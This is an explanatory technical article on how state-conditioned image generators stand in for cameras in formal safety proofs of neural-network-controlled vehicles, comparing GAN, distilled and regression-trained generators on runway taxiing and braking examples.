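# State-conditioned image generators in closed-loop safety proofs for camera-guided vehicles

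## Why a proof about a camera-guided vehicle needs a model of the camera

A state-conditioned image generator is a neural network that takes a few numbers describing where a vehicle is, such as its distance from the centre of a runway and the direction it points in, and returns an image like the one the vehicle's camera would take there. Researchers use these generators in safety proofs for vehicles that steer or brake using a second neural network, which reads camera images. Evidence that such a vehicle is safe usually comes from trials on the road or in a simulator, which cover only the situations tested. A mathematical proof can cover every starting position in a given range, but it needs a mathematical description of each part of the system. Nobody has such a description for a camera looking at the outside world, so the proof uses the generator instead.

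### The closed loop

At every moment the vehicle has a state s, the few physical quantities that its equations of motion update. The camera takes an image, which depends on the state and on a good deal else: the height of the sun, rain, skid marks on the tarmac. These other influences are the nuisance factors, written ξ, and the camera is then a function h(s, ξ) that returns an image. A controller C turns the image into an action, for example a steering angle, and the dynamics f turn state and action into the next state. One turn of the loop, which Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, set out in much the same form, is

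s(t+1) = f( s(t), C( h( s(t), ξ(t) ) ) ).

The next image depends on where the last action took the vehicle, so errors can compound. A controller with a small average error on stored photographs may still steer the vehicle off the runway if its errors near the edge all point outwards. Accuracy on a test set therefore does not establish safety, and the proof has to follow the closed loop over time.

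The proof tracks the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at step t, for any starting state in a given set and any values of the nuisance factors along the way. The vehicle is safe up to some time limit if none of the reachable sets up to that limit contains an unsafe state, such as a position off the runway.

### How such proofs work when the controller reads a few numbers

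Computing a reachable set exactly is rarely feasible when a neural network is in the loop, so researchers compute an overapproximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the true set may not include them.

The tool that handles the network, a verifier, takes the network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that breaks it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's yearly contest, which the verifier α,β-CROWN won. Its example of a typical task consists of a network that classifies handwritten digits, one image, and a limit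 on how far the image's pixels may change. A verifier can also bound the smallest and largest output over the input range, which is more useful for control because it gives the range of actions that the controller might take.

To prove properties of the closed loop, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, start from methods that some of them had helped develop for controllers without a camera. They divide the state space into small boxes called cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the actions the controller can take, and the dynamics turn the cell and those actions into a box of possible next states. Every cell that this box overlaps counts as reachable in one step. Repeating the calculation gives an overapproximated reachable set for any number of steps.

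For controllers that read the state directly, this kind of analysis is now routine enough to have its own contest. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The networks and their inputs are small. A cruise controller reads five numbers, including its own speed and the gap to the car in front, and an advisory system for avoiding mid-air collisions reads three.

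### What goes wrong with pixels

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues divide each of two state variables into 128 intervals, which makes 16,384 cells. Their controller reads images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but dividing the range of each of those 128 pixels into 128 intervals would make about 10^270 cells. Even if each pixel could only be light or dark, there would be more than 10^38.

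Image size alone might not prevent verification. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes classifiers for ordinary photographs with far more pixels than this, and verifiers can handle some of them because they check a small region around one image instead of tiling the whole space. But someone has to specify that region. For the runway, Katz and colleagues say this would mean defining all images in pixel space that look like a runway. For a road, Cai and colleagues say the specification would have to pick out every image with a car five metres ahead, whatever the car looks like and whatever the weather. No known formula does this. Allowing all possible images would not work either, since most arrangements of 128 grey values look like static, and a controller trained on runways may do anything when given static.

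The proof needs a model of which images the camera can produce in each state. A list of every runway image would not be enough, because the proof would then have to allow for an aircraft at the left edge of the runway receiving a picture taken at the right edge, and no controller could be proved safe.

### Why robustness to small pixel changes is a different question

Much of the work on verifying image networks concerns adversarial robustness, meaning whether the output stays the same when each pixel of a given image may change by at most a small amount ε. Taking one photograph per state and letting each pixel change by up to ε does not usefully describe the set of possible images. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) explain in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and that a limit wide enough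 to allow for this excludes almost nothing.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that a white runway line shifts sideways by one pixel over dark tarmac. Some pixels then change by nearly 1. An ε large enough to allow this change at one pixel allows it at all 128, so the neighbourhood of the photograph includes almost every possible image. If ε is small, the image with the shifted line falls outside the neighbourhood, and the proof does not cover it.

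Katz and colleagues add that pixel noise does not capture changes in lighting or marks on the ground. They also mention earlier work on the same taxiing aircraft, in which a search found sequences of noise that would steer it off the runway. But failing to find such a sequence would not prove that none exists.

### Putting a generator in the camera's place

Katz and colleagues propose replacing the camera h(s, ξ) with a trained generator g(s, z). Like the camera, the generator takes the state s as input. It also takes a few latent variables z, each confined to an interval, which stand for the nuisance factors. Its output has the format that the controller C expects, so the two networks can be joined into a single network, C(g(s, z)), that maps the state and latent variables to an action.

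For the taxiing aircraft, this joint network has four inputs, two for the state and two latent, while the controller alone has 128. The pixels are now an intermediate layer, so nobody has to divide them into cells or describe them. The relevant images for a given cell are those the generator returns for the states in that cell and the permitted values of z, which is an exact definition to replace the vague "everything that looks like a runway". Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that a controller which reads the state directly is the special case h(s, ξ) = s, so methods built for that case carry over.

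The loop with the generator in it is the surrogate system:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), C( g( s(t), z(t) ) ) ), with z(t) anywhere in its box.

Every guarantee obtained this way applies to the surrogate system. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal link between their generator and the camera it replaces. A proof can succeed even if the real camera sometimes produces an image that the generator cannot and the controller reacts badly to it. A proof may also fail for a safe vehicle because the generator produces images that no camera would. Because of this second problem, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a deterministic generator, which has no latent variables and returns one image per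 state. This gives tighter sets but leaves variation in lighting or weather out of the analysis.

### Other ways to model a camera

If the scene is simple enough, exact geometry can model the sensor without any training. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) does this for a robot with a laser scanner among known obstacles. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote the equations of a pinhole camera as a network with hand-set weights. This was possible because their landing scene consists of two runway lines in black and white. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can bound every pixel over a range of camera positions in far richer scenes, but only after the scene has been reconstructed in 3D. Image transformations can also work if the picture splits into separate objects that move in a known way. Estornell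 and colleagues rotate and shift the parts of a drawn pendulum or a cart with a pole as the state changes.

A different approach leaves images out altogether. If the controller first estimates a physical quantity and then acts on the estimate, a proof can treat the estimate as the true value plus a bounded error. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) is an early example. The bound has to come from data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) checks empirically that the error model fits the real perception network, while Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use sampled runs to derive bounds that hold with a chosen probability. Such bounds can come from recordings of the real sensor, which is a considerable advantage,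 but the guarantee is then statistical and depends on the sampled runs being representative.

### Two running examples: taxiing and braking

Most of the published proofs with generators concern one of two vehicles, both with a two-dimensional state.

The first is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing down a runway at a constant v = 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its state consists of the crosstrack position p, in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A camera on the right wing takes colour images, which the system crops and shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. How far the aircraft has come along the runway is a nuisance factor, since it decides where the dashes of the centreline appear in the picture. The dynamics are

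p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels and φ is the steering angle. A neural network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The rule only makes sense with angles in degrees. An aircraft five metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, with perfect estimates, would steer by −3.7 degrees and turn back towards the centre at about 3.7 degrees per second. In the version that Cai and colleagues analyse, the state advances in steps of Δt = 0.05 s, while the controller picks a new steering angle only once a second.

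Katz and colleagues require the aircraft to stay on the runway, whose edges are at p = −10 m and p = 10 m, and to move towards the centre. They test the second requirement by checking whether the reachable set shrinks to a region near the centreline and stays there.

In the braking example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle in the driving simulator CARLA. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. A network estimates d from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, grey in one version and coloured in another, and a second network takes this estimate together with the true speed and returns a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times a second. The nuisance factors are lighting and weather. With Δt = 0.05 s, the dynamics as Akinwande and colleagues give them are

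d ← d − vΔt

v ← v − (2.53 + 5.40u) Δt

with decelerations in m/s². (Cai and colleagues print the constants as 0.0042 and 0.009, which appears to be the same law per time step with speed divided by 30.) The car must come to a stop before d reaches zero. Starting states range over distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. Since the car loses 2.53 m/s every second even without braking, it always stops within 12 seconds, and the only question is where.

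In both examples, no controller can keep the vehicle safe from some starting states. An aircraft ten centimetres from the edge and pointing ten degrees outwards crosses it in about an eighth of a second. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, close to a third of the starting states in the range end in a collision whatever the controller does.

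## How a generator is trained to draw the image for a given state

Training a generator requires images paired with the vehicle's state when each was taken. Simulators produce these pairs easily because they set the vehicle's state themselves. For photographs, someone has to measure or estimate each state. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator for a one-tenth-scale car on 20,000 simulated road images, then adjusted it with 400 photographs they had labelled by hand.

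The training pairs don't include values for the latent variables z. Each runway image is labelled with its crosstrack position and heading error, but not with where the centreline dashes fell. A network that learns to predict the image from the state alone has to produce the same image every time it is given the same state, even though the recorded images differ. If a white dash (value 1) covers a pixel in 40% of the images that share a state, and tarmac (value 0.2) shows there in the other 60%, training on squared error pulls the prediction towards the mean, 0.52, a grey that the camera never records at that pixel. Training on absolute error pulls it towards the median, 0.2, which removes the dash.

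The main designs handle this differently. Katz and colleagues train the generator against a second network, and leave how z affects the image to be determined by that training. Geng and colleagues drop z and accept one image per state. Akinwande and colleagues record a physical quantity with each image and use it as z, so z is known during training and ordinary regression works.

### Which variables the generator receives

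A variable belongs among the generator's state inputs if it affects the image and the dynamics model includes it. For the taxiing aircraft, these variables are the crosstrack position p and the heading error θ. The distance travelled along the runway also affects the image and could easily be added to the dynamics model, but Katz and colleagues leave it to the latent variables. A third state variable, also divided into 128 intervals, would increase their 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million.

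Apart from motion blur, a single frame of a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead looks the same whether the car is travelling at 5 m/s or 25 m/s. Cai and colleagues therefore give their braking generator only the distance d and pass the true speed directly to the braking network.

Leaving speed out saves an input and avoids a possible error in the drawn distance. In recordings of a competent driver, the car is usually slow when it is close to an obstacle, so a generator that receives both speed and distance may learn to use speed as a clue to distance. It could then draw the obstacle too far away when the car is both close and fast, which is the case that matters most in a proof of safe braking.

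Not everyone follows this rule. Geng and colleagues give their braking generator both d and v, although they choose the real frame for comparison by distance alone. They sample their training states uniformly, which removes the correlation. Akinwande and colleagues appear to include speed as well, because the layer sizes they list add up to their stated total of 28,591 parameters only with two state inputs, assuming their upsampling layers have the usual 4-by-4 kernels. Their images come from simulated drives under the braking controller, so some correlation remains, though they spread the starting distances and speeds widely.

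In a larger version of their braking problem, Geng and colleagues add brake strength and the car's basic deceleration to the state. The generator does not receive these variables because neither shows in the current frame. They affect only later images, by changing the distances the car reaches.

Conditioning on more variables can also make the generator's task easier. For lane following in CARLA, Ma and colleagues condition on the car's map coordinates as well as its offset from the lane centre and its heading, because the view depends on which street the car is in. For a drone, they use its three-dimensional position and four numbers for its orientation. Coordinates account for variation in the images that the latent variables would otherwise have to represent, but the proof must then either track the coordinates from step to step or fix them in advance.

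### Training against a discriminator

Katz and colleagues train a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from X-Plane 11, each labelled with p and θ. The simulator's colour images measure 200 by 360 pixels, and the generator learns to produce the 8-by-16 grey versions that the controller receives.

The generator passes the state through one dense layer (where every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs) and the two latent variables through another. It arranges the results as small grids of numbers, stacks them, and enlarges the stack with transposed convolutions, which are layers that use learned filters to increase a grid's resolution. This is the standard layout of a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN). Cai and colleagues use a simpler input step for their braking generator, joining the distance and four latent variables into one list of five numbers before the first layer.

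The second network, the discriminator D, receives an image and a state and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit as a confident answer turns out wrong. In the usual form, the discriminator minimises

L_D = −E[ log D(I, s) ] − E[ log(1 − D(g(s, z), s)) ]

and the generator minimises

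L_g = −E[ log D(g(s, z), s) ].

The first average in L_D is over real pairs of image and state, and the others are over states from the data combined with random values of z. The discriminator's loss falls when it gives real images high scores and generated ones low scores, while the generator's loss falls when its images get high scores. Training alternates between the two networks. Akinwande and colleagues retrained this network from the released code, going through the data 750 times in batches of 256 images.

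The generator and the discriminator both need the state as an input. If the discriminator received only the image, a sharp picture of the runway from five metres left of the centreline would pass even when the requested state was five metres right. With the state as a second input, the discriminator can learn to reject the mismatch.

The advantage over plain regression shows at the pixel from the earlier example. A value of 0.52 would give a generated image away at once, since real images contain only 0.2 or 1 at that point. The generator does better by returning a clean dash for some values of z and clean tarmac for others. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

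D(I, s) = p_real(I | s) / ( p_real(I | s) + p_gen(I | s) ),

where the two p's are the densities of real and generated images for that state. If the two distributions agree, D equals one half everywhere and the generator has nothing left to gain. In theory, then, z ends up carrying just the variation that the state does not explain. What each latent variable comes to stand for is left to chance, because nothing in the losses mentions dashes or skid marks.

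### Distilling it into a smaller network

The convolutional generator has 2.76 million parameters, too many for Katz and colleagues to verify together with the controller. They replace it with a plain network that has four hidden layers of 256 units each and 232,000 parameters in total. The units are rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Verifiers handle units of this form well.

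When Katz and colleagues trained a network of this size directly against a discriminator, it suffered mode collapse, producing much the same image whatever the latent values. L_g scores generated images one at a time, so the generator can score well by producing the same convincing image of a state for every z. If that image turns up far more often among the generated images than among the real ones, p_gen exceeds p_real there and D falls. But the generator can then switch to another convincing image for every z, and the cycle repeats. Varying the images with z requires the network to represent several different pictures for one state, which is harder for a small dense network that has to learn even the spatial layout of an image from scratch.

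Collapse would be a problem for a safety proof because it makes the proof easier. The verifier would still check the whole range of z and report success, but it would have covered little more than one image for each state.

The remedy is distillation, in which a large trained network serves as teacher for a small one. Katz and colleagues feed the same state and latent values to both networks and train the student to reproduce the teacher's image, keeping a small contribution from the discriminator. In their first version, Ma and colleagues repeat the procedure with the loss

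L = ‖ g_student(s, z) − g_teacher(s, z) ‖₁ + λ_adv L_adv,

where the first term adds up the absolute pixel differences and L_adv is the score from the discriminator that trained the teacher.

This turns the problem into ordinary regression, because the teacher supplies a definite image for each combination of s and z, which the real data lacked. A student that ignored z would produce one image for each s where the teacher produces several, and the first term would penalise every difference. This penalises collapse in the student only if the teacher has not already collapsed. The student would inherit a teacher's collapse, since copying the teacher perfectly would then mean ignoring z.

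The proof concerns only the student, so it remains sound even if the student copies the teacher imperfectly. Imperfect copying can still make the generated images less like the camera's. Judging by the fidelity figures below, the student for the taxiing aircraft draws images almost as close to the camera's as its teacher does.

Small networks do not always collapse under adversarial training. For the published version of their paper, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) skipped the teacher and trained a network with 256 units per hidden layer directly against a convolutional discriminator. They applied spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, and added a penalty that keeps the generator's weight matrices close to orthogonal. Their generator has ten latent variables. In tests with 2 to 64 latent variables, having more allowed closer matches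 to unseen images, which a fully collapsed generator could not have achieved. They also tried a diffusion model, which starts with a random image and removes noise from it. In the X-Plane setting, controllers trained with the diffusion model had lower rewards and weaker safety bounds than those trained with the GAN.

### A deterministic generator trained on the controller's reactions

Geng and colleagues remove both the latent variables and the discriminator. Their generator passes two state variables through three dense layers and three transposed convolutions to produce a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. It has about 31,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes they give. They train it on states drawn uniformly from the state space, each paired with its camera image.

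The camera affects the closed loop only through the controller C, so the generated image Î need not match the real image I at every pixel, as long as C(Î) is close to C(I). The training method uses this fact twice.

The first place is the weighting of pixels. To find out which parts of an image matter, they slide a small square patch across it, blank out whatever lies beneath, and record how far the controller's action moves. The raw score of a pixel is the average over all the patch positions q that cover it:

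H_ij = average of | C(I^(q)) − C(I) |,

where I^(q) is the image with patch q blanked out. They rescale these scores within each image to run from 0 to 1, giving the saliency ψ_ij, and convert it into a weight between a low value w_l and a high value w_h:

w_ij = w_l + (w_h − w_l) ψ_ij.

The reconstruction loss L_rec is the mean over all pixels of w_ij (Î_ij − I_ij)². An error in the obstacle's outline therefore raises the loss more than an error of the same size in the sky, and nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like. The weights are rescaled separately for each image, so the most influential pixel gets the full weight even in images where no patch changes the action much.

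The second place is the control-consistency loss, which compares the actions directly:

L = L_rec + λ ‖ C(Î) − C(I) ‖².

The reconstruction term is useful even though the action is what counts. Many different images lead to the same action, so the control loss alone gives the generator little guidance on what to draw. The reconstruction term adds thousands of pixel targets per image to the single target supplied by the action.

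Geng and colleagues tested the design on braking and on three standard control problems with simple drawn scenes: CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole; MountainCar, where a weak car rocks itself out of a valley; and Pendulum. They measured fidelity at three levels. Image error is the mean squared pixel difference on unseen images. Action error is the mean absolute difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. Trajectory error is the average difference in state between the real and surrogate loops, run from the same 20 starting states, as a percentage of each variable's range. Each entry below lists results for the conditional GAN, the deterministic generator without the control loss, and the full design, in that order.

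| Problem | Image error | Action error | Trajectory error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.0273 / 0.0019 / 0.0019 | 0.0641 / 0.0382 / 0.0136 | 5.49 / 0.46 / 0.80 |
| MountainCar | 0.0480 / 0.0023 / 0.0029 | 0.3109 / 0.2483 / 0.0184 | 3.52 / 3.05 / 0.07 |
| Pendulum | 0.0076 / 0.0008 / 0.0008 | 0.0201 / 0.0176 / 0.0125 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Braking | 0.0254 / 0.0077 / 0.0080 | 0.1226 / 0.0259 / 0.0254 | 5.26 / 5.28 / 4.45 |

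MountainCar provides the strongest evidence for the control loss. A generator trained without this loss has an image error about twenty times lower than the GAN's, but its action error is still 0.248, an eighth of the full range of actions, compared with 0.311 for the GAN. Adding the loss reduces the action error to 0.018 and makes the two loops almost coincide, though the images become slightly worse. A low image error can easily miss a mistake that matters, because it is an average over 9,216 pixels. If 21 pixels were completely wrong and the rest perfect, the image error would be only 0.0023, but 21 pixels may be enough to misplace a small car.

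The evidence for the control loss is weaker on CartPole and braking. On CartPole, the loss cuts the action error by nearly two thirds, but the trajectory error rises from 0.46% to 0.80%, a change well within the spread across starting states. On braking, the loss barely changes the action error, and the trajectory error falls from 5.28% to 4.45%. In a separate series of tests, the same two settings gave 3.87% and 3.65%, so the two series differ by more than the effect of the loss.

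The braking results also show that a smaller action error does not always make the loop more faithful. The GAN's action error is nearly five times that of the deterministic generator, yet their trajectories are equally far from the real ones. Small errors in the same direction can add up over 20 steps, while larger errors in varying directions partly cancel. The test may also contribute, since its "real" loop can only use the stored frame nearest in distance.

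The ablation does not show how much the saliency weights help, because the version without the control loss still uses them. Moving from the GAN to the deterministic generator both removes the latent variables and replaces the adversarial loss, so the improvement in image error may come as much from the new loss as from removing the latents.

### When the control loss takes over

The factor λ sets the balance between drawing the scene and matching the action. Geng and colleagues varied it from 0 to 100. On MountainCar, raising it from 0 to 0.1 cut the action error from 0.249 to 0.020 and hardly affected the images. Raising it further to 100 reduced the action error only to 0.013, while the image error grew to more than six times its value at λ = 0. The other three problems followed the same pattern, with image errors at λ = 100 between 2.8 and 10.8 times those at λ = 0.

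Trajectory errors stayed small even then. Geng and colleagues conclude that the generator has begun to fit the given controller instead of the camera, and they settle on λ = 0.1. (For braking alone, λ = 1 would have served them better: it halved the trajectory error to 1.92% with little loss in the image.)

Such fitting does no harm in a proof about one fixed controller as long as the generated image, however strange it looks, produces the right action in each state. But training compares actions only at the sampled states. Between them, the main reason to expect the right action is that the generated image resembles the real one, and a large λ weakens that reason. The generator also becomes less useful once someone retrains the controller, because images tuned to the old network's outputs may affect the new one differently.

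Akinwande and colleagues avoid the issue by fitting their generator to images alone, without reference to the controller or the proof. This let them use the same generator with three different perception networks.

### Regression with recorded conditions

For the colour version of the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 simulated drives in CARLA, totalling 13,056 frames, with the controller acting on the true state. They chose a fixed sun altitude between 0 and 90 degrees for each drive. Each frame is therefore paired with its state and its sun altitude, which is the grounded latent z. They split the data by drive, with 150 for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing, so that no test image comes from a drive used to train the generator. Splitting individual frames at random would have put near-duplicates, recorded a twentieth of a second apart, in both the training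 and test sets.

The network first expands the state into 32 grids of 4 by 4 numbers. Three transposed convolutions then double the resolution in turn until the image measures 32 by 32 pixels. The latent variable does not enter at the start, as it does in the GANs. It acts near the end, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which stretches and shifts a whole channel h at once:

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z),

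where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The network applies this once to its last set of feature grids and once to the image itself, just before a final function that limits the pixel values. Because γ and β start at zero, training begins with a generator that depends on the state alone and learns the effect of the sun on top of it. Since FiLM treats every position in a channel alike, the arrangement encourages the state to determine the geometry and the latent variable to determine the appearance.

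With z known for every image, there is no need for a discriminator. The loss compares the generated image with the recorded one, o:

L = ‖ g(s, z) − o ‖₁ + 1 − SSIM( g(s, z), o ).

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y within small windows. In each window it takes the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_xy, and computes

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ( (μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂) ),

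where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. A blurred picture can have the right brightness everywhere and still score badly, because it varies less within each window than the original does. The SSIM term thus works against the smearing that pixel-by-pixel losses encourage.

The colour generator has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN that Cai and colleagues built for the same task. It trains in about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

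### How the generators compare on unseen images

Akinwande and colleagues compared their generators with the earlier GANs on both running examples. The root mean square error (RMSE) is measured on pixel values between 0 and 1. Lower RMSE and higher SSIM are better.

| Problem | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN, Katz and colleagues (retrained) | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
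| Taxiing | Distilled GAN, Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Convolutional GAN, Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
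| Braking, colour | Self-attention GAN, Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The regression-trained generators perform better in every comparison, and in the road-driving case they use a small fraction of the parameters. But the figures overstate their advantage in several ways.

Akinwande and colleagues rendered their own frames and tested how well the GANs of Cai and colleagues reproduced them. The GANs' training data are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether they include the test frames. A mismatch between the training data and the test frames seems more likely to matter than an overlap. If the GANs trained on a different road, obstacle or camera setting, part of their error reflects the change of scene, and they may have matched their own simulator images much better.

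In the colour comparison, the new generator also receives the sun altitude of each test frame, while the GAN's latent variables are fixed at the centre of their range. The GAN therefore produces only one image per distance, which is compared with both morning and midday frames. In the grey comparison, where neither generator receives the altitude, the new generator's advantage in RMSE shrinks from 38% to 10%. The scenes and networks also differ between the two versions, so lighting may not explain the whole change.

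A more general problem with scoring GANs this way is that it favours a blurred mean over realistic variation. Suppose a generator reproduced the camera's variation perfectly. If a random image from it were compared with a random real image for the same state, the expected squared error at each pixel would be twice the pixel's variance. A network that always returned the blurred mean would have half that error. For the pixel with the dash, the expected error is 0.31 for the perfect generator and 0.15 for the blurred mean. An image from a GAN with its latent variables at the centre is not quite a random draw, but this scoring puts it at much the same disadvantage.

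The distilled taxiing GAN's squared error is 1.6 times that of the equally large regression-trained network, and the ratio on the grey road is 1.25. Both ratios are below two, so RMSE alone cannot show that the GANs are worse models of the camera. Geng and colleagues found 3- to 17-fold gaps in image error, which are too large for random variation to explain, and their drawn scenes contain little of it anyway.

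The SSIM figures are harder to dismiss, since blur lowers that score. On the grey road the difference between 0.449 and 0.713 is large, and it is consistent with the example images that Akinwande and colleagues show, in which the GANs reproduce the overall brightness but lose the structure of the scene. However, their own generators, unlike the GANs, were trained directly on SSIM.

The taxiing comparison is the cleanest. All the generators use the 10,000 frames that Katz and colleagues released, and all have their latent variables set to the centre. Akinwande and colleagues set aside 1,002 frames for testing and retrained the convolutional GAN without them, because its original weights were not available. For the distilled GAN they used the released version, whose teacher had trained on all 10,000 frames, including the test frames. Despite this advantage, it has an SSIM of 0.849, against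 0.904 for the new network of the same size. On the runway, the newer method improves moderately on a GAN whose images were already close to the simulator's. On the road, the GANs were poor to begin with, and even the new generators have errors several times those on the runway.

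## What the remaining latent variables represent and how well they separate from the state

The fidelity comparisons above mostly held the latent variables z at the centre of their range. A safety proof has to cover the whole range, called the latent box, so its result depends on how z changes the image. If z changes only the lighting, the proof covers variation in lighting, but if z also shifts the runway sideways, the proof includes views from positions outside the cell.

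### Free noise

Katz and colleagues trained their taxiing generator with two latent variables, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They meant the pair to account for the aircraft's distance along the runway, but the training does not determine what each variable controls. One may move the centreline dashes while the other has little effect, or both may move them, and this may differ from one heading to the next.

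Latent variables can only represent things that vary in the training images. All 10,000 images come from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, so widening the latent box would not make the generator produce images of rain.

After a first round of verification, the researchers found that the generator often drew artefacts when the latent values were near the edge of their range, so they cut the range to ±0.8. The smaller square excludes 36% of the latent values used in training (1 − 0.8²), but the share of images lost may be much smaller because different latent values can give nearly the same picture. To check, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce, and the cut changed these distances little overall. A smaller range can only make a proof easier, so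 the cut is justified only if no camera would produce the discarded images. The distances support this on the whole, though a summary over all the training images could hide the loss of a dash position at one heading.

### How much of the noise a proof covers

Cai and colleagues list their braking generator with four latent variables, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the proof, each of them stays within ±0.01. The probability that one such variable Z falls in this range is

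P(|Z| ≤ 0.01) ≈ 0.02 / √(2π) ≈ 0.00798,

and for four independent variables it is 0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹. About one training draw in 250 million lands in the box. A typical draw lies 1.9 units from the centre, while the corners of the box are only 0.02 away.

With the latent variables limited to ±0.01, the generator returns practically one image per distance unless it is extremely sensitive near zero, so the proof covers hardly any of the variation in lighting and weather that these variables represent. Cai and colleagues do not explain why they chose this range, but they say that larger ranges will require more scalable verification, which suggests that the choice was partly due to limited computing power.

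The width of a latent range means little by itself, because a network can make up for small inputs with large weights. The share of the training distribution that the range covers is more useful. For their comparisons, Geng and colleagues trained a braking GAN on two latent variables between −0.05 and 0.05, then verified it over the same range. That range looks narrow, but it covers all the latent values used in training.

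| Generator | Latent variables | Values in training | Values in the proof | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing GAN | 2 | uniform, ±1 | ±0.8 | 0.64 |
| Braking GAN, grey | 4 | standard normal | ±0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| GANs compared with the deterministic generator | 2 | uniform, ±0.8 or ±0.05 | the same | 1 |
| Colour braking generator with a grounded latent | 1 | sun altitude, 0° to 90° | the same | 1 |

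### What separation means and how it fails

A generator separates the state from the latent variables z if changing z never changes the state shown in the image, and if each state can appear under all the conditions the latent box represents.

Suppose the first requirement fails for the taxiing aircraft. Each cell is 17 cm wide and spans 0.47° of heading, so with perfect estimates of position and heading, the steering rule gives angles that differ by at most 0.33° within a cell. If z can shift the drawn runway by half a metre either way, the cell's images include views from half a metre beyond each side, and the range of steering angles grows to 1.07°. The result is still a valid overapproximation as long as some value of z gives an image with the right position. But the extra width accumulates from step to step, and the proof may fail even if the controller is safe.

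The second requirement fails when the training data link a condition to the state. For example, if test drivers stopped early at dusk, the data might contain no dusk images with the obstacle closer than 30 metres. A conditional GAN learns which images occur at each distance, so it would learn not to generate dusk images at 10 metres. Its discriminator would penalise them because that combination never occurs among the real pairs. The proof can then succeed without covering close obstacles in poor light. This failure is more dangerous than the loose proof because it cannot be detected from the result.

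A generator that takes the sun's altitude as an input fails differently on the same data. Given a distance of 10 metres and a low sun, it extrapolates an image from other distances. The proof includes this combination, but nobody has compared the image with a real one.

### Testing for both failures

The first failure should show up when someone holds the state fixed, moves z through its box, and passes each image to the perception network. If r(I) is the network's estimate of, say, crosstrack position, the quantity to measure is

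Δ(s) = max over z of r(g(s, z)) − min over z of r(g(s, z)).

A Δ much smaller than the width of a cell is harmless. Sampling z gives only a lower bound on Δ, but a verifier can compute an upper bound because the generator and perception network together form the kind of joint network it already handles.

A large Δ may occur because the generator moved the runway, or because it drew the runway correctly but in lighting where the perception network estimates the state incorrectly. The second is a real fault in the controller, and the proof should include it. Rendering the same state in the simulator under varied conditions can distinguish the two. If the estimates vary just as widely on those images, the perception network is the cause.

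A more accurate network, used only to estimate the state from the image, would also help. Akinwande and colleagues have one for the colour braking problem with a mean error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller network in their main proof. The cells are 0.6 m wide.

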